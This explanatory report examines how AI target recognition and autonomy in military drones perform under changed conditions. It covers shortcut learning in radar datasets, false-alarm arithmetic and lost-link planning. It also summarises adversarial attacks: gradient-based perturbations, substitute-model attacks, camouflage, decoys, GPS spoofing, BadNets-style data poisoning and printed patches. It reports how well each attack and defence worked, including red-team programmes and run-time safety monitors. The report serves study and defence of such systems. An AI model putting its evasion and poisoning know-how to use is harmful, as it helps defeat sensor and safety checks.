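US military research agencies released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, in the late 1990s. It has been the main benchmark for radar recognition ever since, and modern networks identify about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, describes how researchers came to distrust that figure. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods scored well by using ground clutter that the training and test images shared. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

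The vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect its radar echo. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, a model could identify the type from the grass alone. The collection details that might confirm whether the vehicles were placed this way are not public.

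Shaya repeated the test with a modern network, blanking out the middle of each image to leave only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles.

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two of the scenes and tested them on the other three. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct 2.5% of the time.

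| Part of the image shown | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the misleading background raised the network's accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, but more than two thirds of its answers were still wrong. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In new scenes, it identified 16.8% of the whole images correctly. In familiar conditions, it identified vehicles from the background alone more often than the first network did, so the additional radar training had apparently made it rely more on the background.

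Viewing angle also affects accuracy. When the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, accuracy averaged 57%. It fell to 39% and 26% for differences of 30 and 45 degrees. A small change of route can produce a 15-degree difference. An aircraft 3 kilometres up looks down at 45 degrees on a vehicle 3 kilometres away across the ground, and at 30 degrees on one 5.2 kilometres away.

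### When military vehicles are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose an aircraft flies over 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. In familiar conditions, its detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In unfamiliar conditions, it finds only 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

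| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9.5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 299.7 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 9 in 100 | About 2 in 100 |

The general formula is

P(military | alarm) = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π))

where π is the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. With so few military vehicles, f matters most. For half the alarms to be right at s = 95%, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

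A remote operator normally filters these alarms by looking at each image. At ten seconds per alarm, that would take about 18 minutes in familiar conditions and 51 in unfamiliar ones. The operator would reject most of the civilian cars but would not find the vehicles that the detector missed. If the link is cut, the operator cannot check the alarms, and any software that acts on them does so even though more than 90% are false.

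Checking each vehicle twice with the same camera helps much less than it would if the errors were independent, because a lorry that resembles a military truck in one image will probably resemble it in the next. With independent errors, about 9 of the 10 military vehicles would trigger both alarms in familiar conditions, along with only one civilian vehicle.

### What a score means after conditions change

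A planner could use a detector's scores to ignore doubtful alarms if the scores stayed calibrated, but calibration depends on how common the objects are. If engineers calibrate a detector on test images in which half the vehicles are military, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. Where only 1 vehicle in 1,000 is military, the same evidence gives a probability of just under 1%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common military vehicles are in the area, but in a denied environment they may not know.

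Changes in the images disturb calibration too. Researchers often measure it by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N the total. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network that reads digits had an average gap of 1.5 percentage points on images from the two collections used in training. On a third collection the gap was 16.2 points. Digits are much simpler than aerial scenes, so the figure illustrates the effect and does not predict its size on a drone.

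The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two possible labels and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Engineers choose T using labelled images from the conditions they expect, but an aircraft in unexpected conditions has no labelled images for choosing a new value. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changing conditions, adds that the miscalibration can differ between object types, sizes and parts of the image, so one constant would not correct it everywhere. Rescaling also cannot restore missing detections. In the severe low-light tests, accuracy was close to zero at every score threshold.

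### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is software that flags inputs unlike the training data. For single objects, it computes a familiarity score and rejects anything below a threshold. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses a common measure called FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar objects that pass when engineers set the threshold to let 95% of familiar ones through. Even if unfamiliar types were rare among the 10,000 vehicles, the software would reject about 500 familiar ones at that threshold, and without a communications link no operator could review the rejections.

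A detector may mistake an unknown object for a known type or overlook it entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect unknown objects, counts these two failures separately. A check that runs only on the detector's bounding boxes cannot catch an overlooked object, because the detector drew no box around it.

Shaya's radar tests show how common the first kind of failure can be in a network with no "unknown" label. The network trained on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on 10 other types at only one of them. When the angles were 45 degrees apart and the network was shown those 10 types at the missing angle, it assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the other 30 types and got 9% right. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the look of that angle with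 the 30 types. Its accuracy on those 30 was 68.6%, so a user who checked only them could easily overlook the problem.

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) try to reject unknown vehicles by combining many neural networks trained on simulated radar images. A flaw in the simulator would still affect all of the networks.

Other monitors look for a change in the whole stream of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such monitors on speed as well as on whether they detect the change. Speed matters because an aircraft flying at 30 m/s and taking one image a second would travel 3 kilometres before a monitor that needs 100 images raised an alarm.

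Simpler checks do not use the network. Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose measuring the light level on board and restricting the detector when it is too dark. Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle with the angles in the training data for each vehicle type, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Both checks need little computation, but they cover only conditions that engineers anticipated. Without a communications link, the software also cannot reach an analyst and can only withhold the label.

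### Object type and legal status

A correct label for a person or vehicle may not show whether attacking them is lawful. Autonomous weapons apply force using what ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls a generalised target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on context, and a person's status can change shortly before a strike. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected while still in uniform. ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants.

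The training data for ordinary detectors do not record this difference. The SARD images show actors playing injured or lost people, and the detectors in *AegisBench* learned only to find a person. Liezenga and colleagues used just two labels, "person" and "vehicle", and acknowledge that an operator would still have to judge the threat.

Developers could add labels for some visible signs. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows an ordinary detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. According to the paper, recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people who are out of the fight ranges "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". The argument is strongest for symbols, which are designed to be seen. But most protected people carry no emblem, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*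 (2023) observes, so a system would have to infer their status from their condition and situation.

More training images cannot solve every such case. A wounded soldier lying still and a soldier lying in ambush may look the same from above. If two images are identical, any fixed network gives them the same label, even when one person is protected and the other is not. Telling them apart may require knowing what happened a minute earlier or what the person intends, and someone labelling the image afterwards may not have that information.

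## Deliberate deception of sensors and models

An opponent can search for inputs that make a detector fail and use them repeatedly, whereas snow or dusk degrades it only by accident. A system can therefore do far worse against a determined opponent than its test results suggest.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Test accuracy is an average over images that somebody happened to collect. An opponent is interested in the worst image that they can bring about:

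average error = E[L(f(x), y)]

error under attack = E[max L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here f is the network, x an image, y the correct answer, L the loss and δ a change to the image. The maximum is over every change the opponent can make.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of vehicles, and an opponent has a copy of it and can test covers on it. If each cover has an independent 1% chance of hiding the vehicle, 300 tries give a 95% chance of finding one that works. The opponent can then put that cover on every vehicle.

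The search does not have to be blind. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation shows how it changes with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why this is so effective. If n pixel values each have a weight of size w and each changes by ε, the score changes by

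about ε·w·√n if the signs are random

ε·w·n if the opponent chooses the signs

A colour image 640 pixels square has about 1.2 million values, so the chosen pattern moves the score roughly 1,100 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison shows why resisting noise is weak evidence that a model can resist an opponent. Pham (2017) complained in a US Army laboratory presentation, *AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge*, that the "adversarial" conditions in the research literature were still mostly benign, such as random noise.

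Keeping the network secret helps less than one might expect, because an attacker can train a substitute and design the attack on that. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, to attack a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes.

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy |
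|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Nothing about the design or training data | 18% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

The network was simple, and the attacker could alter any pixel directly. An opponent outside the vehicle normally has to change the scene or the signals that reach the sensors.

### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

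Deceiving a detector can require no mathematics. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, tells a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) about eight US Marines and a detection system from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days training the system to detect Marines walking around it, then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

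Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and no public data accompany it. It covers one day, eight people and a system trained for less than a week, so it cannot be used to estimate how often detectors fail in general. Adding somersaults to the training data might well have enabled the system to detect the Marines who somersaulted. But to evade the system, the Marines needed only a rough idea of what it had learned, and a human guard would probably have noticed the box moving.

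Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of concealment against radar by adding simulated reflections from small metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. With reflectors on the vehicles, the detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered elsewhere had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. They also considered the tactic poor because the reflectors' bright reflections draw attention to their location.

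Decoys cause the opposite error, a false alarm. A good dummy tank might also fool a person looking at the same image, so it doesn't exploit a flaw in the network. The detector in the earlier example, which searched 10,000 vehicles for 10 military ones, already raised about 100 false alarms. A hundred convincing dummies would add about 95 more.

Spoofing can also control how an aircraft moves. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns et al., 2014) describes a test in which false GPS signals indicated that a small helicopter drone was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend. On an aircraft that also matches images to a map, a false satellite position can put the search area over the wrong ground, where the matching network may match the image to similar-looking terrain.

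Odometry limits how large a position error such a deception can introduce unnoticed. After 5 kilometres at 1% drift, the aircraft's own estimate is accurate to about 50 metres, so it can expose a false position 500 metres away but not one 30 metres away. This works only if engineers keep one odometry track that satellite fixes never correct. Otherwise, the software judges each new fix against an estimate already shifted by the false fixes it has accepted.

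### Tampering with training data and maps

An opponent can also interfere long before take-off through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the network learns a hidden fault. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. Ordinary testing would not reveal this fault, because the test images contain no sticker. When they retrained the network for another task, the fault remained and lowered accuracy by 25% on average whenever the sticker was present.

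Military developers are exposed to poisoning because they often start from networks trained on public data. Retraining on trusted images may not remove a fault already in the network. ArtIAMAS's *Building Secure, Resilient, and Connected Systems*, which describes joint research by the US Army and the University of Maryland, includes a project on protecting unmanned vehicles from poisoned data and models. It lists planned demonstrations but no measured results.

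Maps carry a similar risk, especially public ones such as OpenStreetMap that volunteers can edit. A few false buildings would probably do little harm, since they would be inconsistent with hundreds of other features. Moving a whole district by the same amount would be more dangerous because its features would still be consistent with one another. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a map since its release, but not that the map was accurate when it was released. Comparing the map with older copies and independent satellite images would help to detect errors.

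### Printed patterns seen from the air

Researchers have paid most attention to adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make a network miss or mislabel an object. These patches can be very effective in digital tests, but results outdoors vary widely.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared digital and physical attacks on YOLOv3, an older detector. In the digital test, an adversarial pattern on the car's roof cut mean average precision from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so simply covering the roof accounted for more than two thirds of the drop.

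The field results cover cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. They show how much of the detector's usual score for the car remained.

| Location | Pattern on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | 20–34% | 43–75% |
| Car park | 21–75% | Not reported |

If the usual score is 0.9, keeping 20% of it gives 0.18, which most systems would ignore. Keeping 75% gives 0.68, which would normally still count as a detection. On screen, the strips had worked better than the roof pattern, lowering the score by 86% compared with 73% for the roof pattern. Woo and Lee suggest that how well the strips work depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. Light had no consistent effect. On the side street, shade made almost no difference to the attack on one car and strengthened it on the other.

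Woo and Lee credit the field results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), so the two papers should not count as independent trials. Du and colleagues concluded that the threat was realistic. The field results include no comparison with a random pattern, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the pattern's design.

By contrast, printed patterns were much less effective in a trial in the Californian desert. RAND researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patterns on the vehicle and on the ground. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero on screen, but *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the printed versions "entirely ineffective". The RAND report, which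 appears to describe the same trial, says they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Part of the assessment was qualitative, and none of the detectors suited the setting; one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a pattern.

Altitude alone cannot explain why patterns worked at 60 metres in one trial and failed above 30 in another. What the camera records depends on

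pixels across the pattern = width of pattern / (distance × angle per pixel)

At twice the distance, the pattern covers half as many pixels in each direction and loses its fine detail. A larger pattern or a longer lens compensates. The trials also used different detectors, so their altitude limits are not directly comparable.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) separated these factors in simulation. Its main results are for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The table shows how often a roof pattern, viewed from almost directly above, made the model lose a vehicle it had previously found.

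| Altitude | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The success rate also depended on angle, and over all altitudes it was 29% within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied less with light, staying between 11% and 17% from morning to evening. Against four object detectors, the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the effect of an ordinary marking of the same size.

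Attacks work less well in the field than on screen partly because the attacker knows less in advance. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to a single image, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A pattern designed to work on many vehicles and from many viewpoints erased 6.5%. The second figure is more relevant in the field because an opponent there cannot choose the drone's exact viewpoint.

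Shrestha and colleagues also printed the pattern and photographed it on two toy-sized vehicles. It failed in all 21 comparisons at the simulated altitudes, which gives an upper limit of 13% on the true success rate at 95% confidence, so the test does not rule out the 12% seen in simulation. The 21 comparisons came from only seven poses, and counting only the poses as independent raises the limit to about 35%. The researchers warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

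These trials suggest that printed patterns pose little threat to an aircraft that views them from far away or at an angle. They are a greater threat to a small drone that has to fly low. Zhang and colleagues argue that even if a pattern had a 99% success rate, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. But successive frames are not independent, so the gaps could be much longer.

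### What defences achieve

In **adversarial training**, engineers generate misleading inputs during training and teach the network the right answers. They choose weights that minimise the error under attack instead of the average error. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018), training against small changes to every pixel of tiny photographs raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later methods do better. The protection mainly covers the kinds of change used in training, and a patch is a different kind of change from small alterations across the whole image.

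**Certified robustness.** A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an image with random noise added and take the most common label. That label is then guaranteed, with high confidence, within a radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the label, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. On a large set of everyday photographs, 49% of the answers were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5.

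That radius is very small. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover even that change, and a visible sticker is far outside the radius. Other certificates deal specifically with patches, but they have to assume a maximum patch size.

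Computing time is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The smallest detector in the earlier comparison processed 43.7 images per second at 10 watts, and at that speed the copies for one image would take 38 minutes.

**Several sensors.** A pattern that misleads a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the two cameras' outputs. Suppose a pattern fools the colour camera 60% of the time and the thermal camera 20% of the time, independently.

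| Rule for raising an alarm | Hiding a real vehicle works | Passing off a decoy works |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects a vehicle | 12% | 68% |
| Both cameras detect a vehicle | 68% | 12% |

The rule that protects best against hiding is the weaker one against decoys. An opponent who knows about both cameras will try to deceive both at once, so figures that assume the cameras are deceived independently may be too optimistic.

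Some defences reduce a network's accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues considered training several networks on separate parts of the data, so that a replacement would be ready if an opponent stole one. Each network had less data to learn from, and accuracy under attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Defences often look strong until somebody designs an attack specifically for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. A useful evaluation therefore needs a red team, a group that plays the opponent and adapts its attacks to the defence.

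DARPA (2019) set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific, known attacks. Its aim was to develop defences against broad classes of attack and better ways to test them. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a virtual test platform called Armory, a software toolbox for attacks and defences, training material, and APRICOT, a dataset for measuring how well physical patches work.

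GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art but gave no figures for how much protection they provide. The tools are valuable because other researchers can use them to check a claimed defence, but they are not evidence that any fielded drone is safe.

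Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems. DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks are still largely unknown. The programme's manager told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that researchers had focused too much on the model, when an opponent could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links.

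SABER's red team will attack ground vehicles first and then drones, in exercises planned to last nine months each. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the team to consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras.

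No results from SABER appear to be public. The latest news is about contracts. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract for a team it leads, which will last until about 2028 if it runs its full two years.

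### Deception without a data link

Losing the communications link makes deception harder to notice and correct. An operator watching the video might notice a cardboard box moving across a road or a strange pattern on a roof, but one who reviews only the detector's alarms is less likely to.

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that noticed a failure and replaced the equipment faster had the advantage. In their account, noticing an attack on an AI system depends partly on luck and spot checks. Developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, while distributing new software can take hours. They recommend support teams that can respond quickly. Such a team cannot send even a finished correction to an aircraft that is out of contact. If the aircraft never returns, evidence of the attack is lost with it, so the same attack may work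 on the next one.

Sources disagree about how much correcting a model would achieve. Zhang and colleagues consider updating a model against a particular example often trivial once someone has found it. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning as they would ordinary software. The radar test fits both views, because retraining almost eliminated the effect of one kind of reflector, but the test did not show that the detector would resist a different trick.

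A vehicle with no working communications link has one advantage, since an opponent cannot use the link to send it false commands or alter its software in flight. This matters because ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has access, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

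The advantage is smaller if the vehicle still accepts commands from its operator, since the receiver must then distinguish genuine commands from forged ones. Flying without communications also doesn't protect the vehicle from a poisoned neural network or a false map loaded before take-off, or from anything an opponent puts in front of its cameras.

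## Decisions after contact with the operator is lost

When the data link fails, onboard software has to choose what the vehicle does next. Operators usually narrow the choice before take-off by setting a lost-link behaviour, a response that begins once the link has been down for a certain time. Common options are to hold, return, land or continue.

| Behaviour | What the vehicle does | What can happen without a reliable position |
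|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles or hovers until the link comes back | Wind carries it away from the holding point |
| Return | Flies back to its starting point or a safe area | It misses the runway or crosses airspace it should avoid |
| Land | Descends where it is or at a chosen site | It comes down on unknown ground |
| Continue | Carries on with its stored mission | It flies the right route in the wrong place |

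A fixed-wing aircraft circling at a constant bank angle moves with the air, so a 10 m/s wind carries it 36 kilometres in an hour. Returning home may restore the signals by taking the aircraft away from a jammer. But suppose its camera can find the runway only from within 500 metres. If its position error is 1% of the distance flown without satellite navigation, an aircraft that lost the signal more than 50 kilometres from home could not rely on finding the runway. With a 10% error, the limit is 5 kilometres.

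Vehicles that can stop have an easier choice. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can stop in a safe place, while fixed-wing aircraft have to keep flying, for example in a safe circle.

### Search and learned policies

A preset behaviour cannot respond to a new threat or a blocked route, so developers also put planning software on board. One approach is to search over a model. The software stores a map, the vehicle's speed and fuel, and the known dangers, then calculates where different sequences of actions would lead. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost:

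minimise Σ c(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t (position, speed and fuel), aₜ the action, c the cost and f the model that predicts the next state.

The plan is reliable only if f is accurate. Suppose an aircraft flies at 30 m/s, has an hour of battery left and is 90 kilometres from home. In still air the flight takes 50 minutes, so the planner accepts it. With an unexpected headwind of 10 m/s, the battery runs out 18 kilometres short of home. The software could detect the wind early and choose a nearer landing site, but only if it can still measure the aircraft's speed over the ground.

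Searching for the best option also tends to select options that the model overrates. For example, ten routes might each carry a true 10% risk of losing the aircraft, while the planner's estimates have random errors of about 3 percentage points. The route that looks safest would then have an estimated risk of about 5.4% on average, although its true risk is still 10%.

The alternative is a policy, a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network in simulation to maximise

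E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The long computation happens before take-off, so the network can react very quickly in flight. The system in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) switches between several policies trained for different parts of a dogfight. It beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, in a simulator.

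A policy can fail when its inputs no longer match those in training. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, with a policy that adjusts their speed to keep them apart. The policy had trained on accurate positions. When it received accurate positions in the simulation, two drones came within 100 metres of each other 0.02 times per run on average. With the most severe false positions, off by up to 60 metres in each direction, the average rose to 0.67.

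False positions would mislead a search planner too, but an engineer can find a wrong wind speed in the planner's model and correct it. A learned policy's assumptions are harder to find and correct because they are spread over thousands or millions of weights. DARPA's Learning Introspective Control project aims to make such corrections while a vehicle is operating. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the software compares the vehicle's behavior with a learned model of how it should behave, and changes the control rules if damage or another unexpected event has made them unsuitable. The project's initial work used a small tracked robot.

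### CODE and planning without a link

Before DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, a drone that lost contact with its operator would revert to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE tested what a group of aircraft could do beyond this preset response. The programme aimed to let one human commander supervise several aircraft that would find and engage targets under established rules of engagement, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

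DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and the testers then cut off communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft divided up the tasks, searched for targets and carried out mock engagements, including some against targets that appeared unexpectedly.

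The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real drones and up to 14 virtual ones in four runs. DARPA says the drones achieved their objectives without communications or GPS, but gives no position errors or success rates. The targets were virtual, so the runs did not test whether software could recognise real ones. The drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft CODE was meant for. DARPA scaled the virtual threats to match, but slower drones also cover less ground without GPS, so they build up less drift.

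The aircraft shared information with one another using minimal communication, so at least some links between them probably worked in the "denied" conditions. A drone on its own, or one whose links to its neighbours are also jammed, would have a harder task.

Reconnaissance is a less risky use of the same idea, because a system that picks the wrong object just takes a useless photograph. ASDNews' *Artificial Intelligence Powers Novel ISR Capability for Operations in Denied Communications Environments* (2020) carries Lockheed Martin's account of a pod on an F-16 that located a target, planned a route to it and photographed it during a simulated loss of communications.

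### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes 12 flights in December 2022 in which learned controllers flew combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying what they were.

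By September 2023 the jet was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in all, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

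Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently of its software but did not need to during the dogfights. The lack of intervention is little evidence of who flew better, and the Defense Department had not disclosed the winner by the time DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour.

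More recent flights gave the controller real sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, with an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracking the target. The company does not say how many attempts failed, if any.

The X-62A flights are good evidence that a learned controller can handle a fast jet, but weaker evidence that it can do so without satellite navigation or communications. The published accounts mention no jamming of satellite navigation, and a safety pilot was always there to take over. An unmanned aircraft without a link needs software to do that pilot's job. In April 2026, the X-62A team also tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

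### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance adds a simple, checked monitor to a complex controller and lets the monitor take over when a safety limit is about to be crossed. In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, it works as a loop:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there.
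3. If the backup would still keep the vehicle within its limits, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the backup at once, while it can still work.
5. The learned controller regains control when the danger has passed.

The check has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits and already doomed. A ground vehicle moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of

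v² / (2a)

to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the vehicle is 30 metres from a wall it has not hit anything yet, but a collision is unavoidable.

This approach is attractive for machine learning because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the neural network, and can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle and no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from that model.

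A sudden switch can be rough on the aircraft and its crew, so some designs blend the commands:

command = (1 − λ) · requested + λ · backup

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested this on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a map boundary the aircraft must not cross). The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Pilots tried to break the limits, and the system passed all 14 test points, although the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g.

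In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It treats both the same way, but a neural network might produce command sequences that no pilot would try. The 14 successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best record among systems of this kind. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

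In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those were independent, the true failure rate under test conditions was probably below about 1 in 560. Counts of aircraft saved in service vary with date and definition:

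- AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots up to July 2020.
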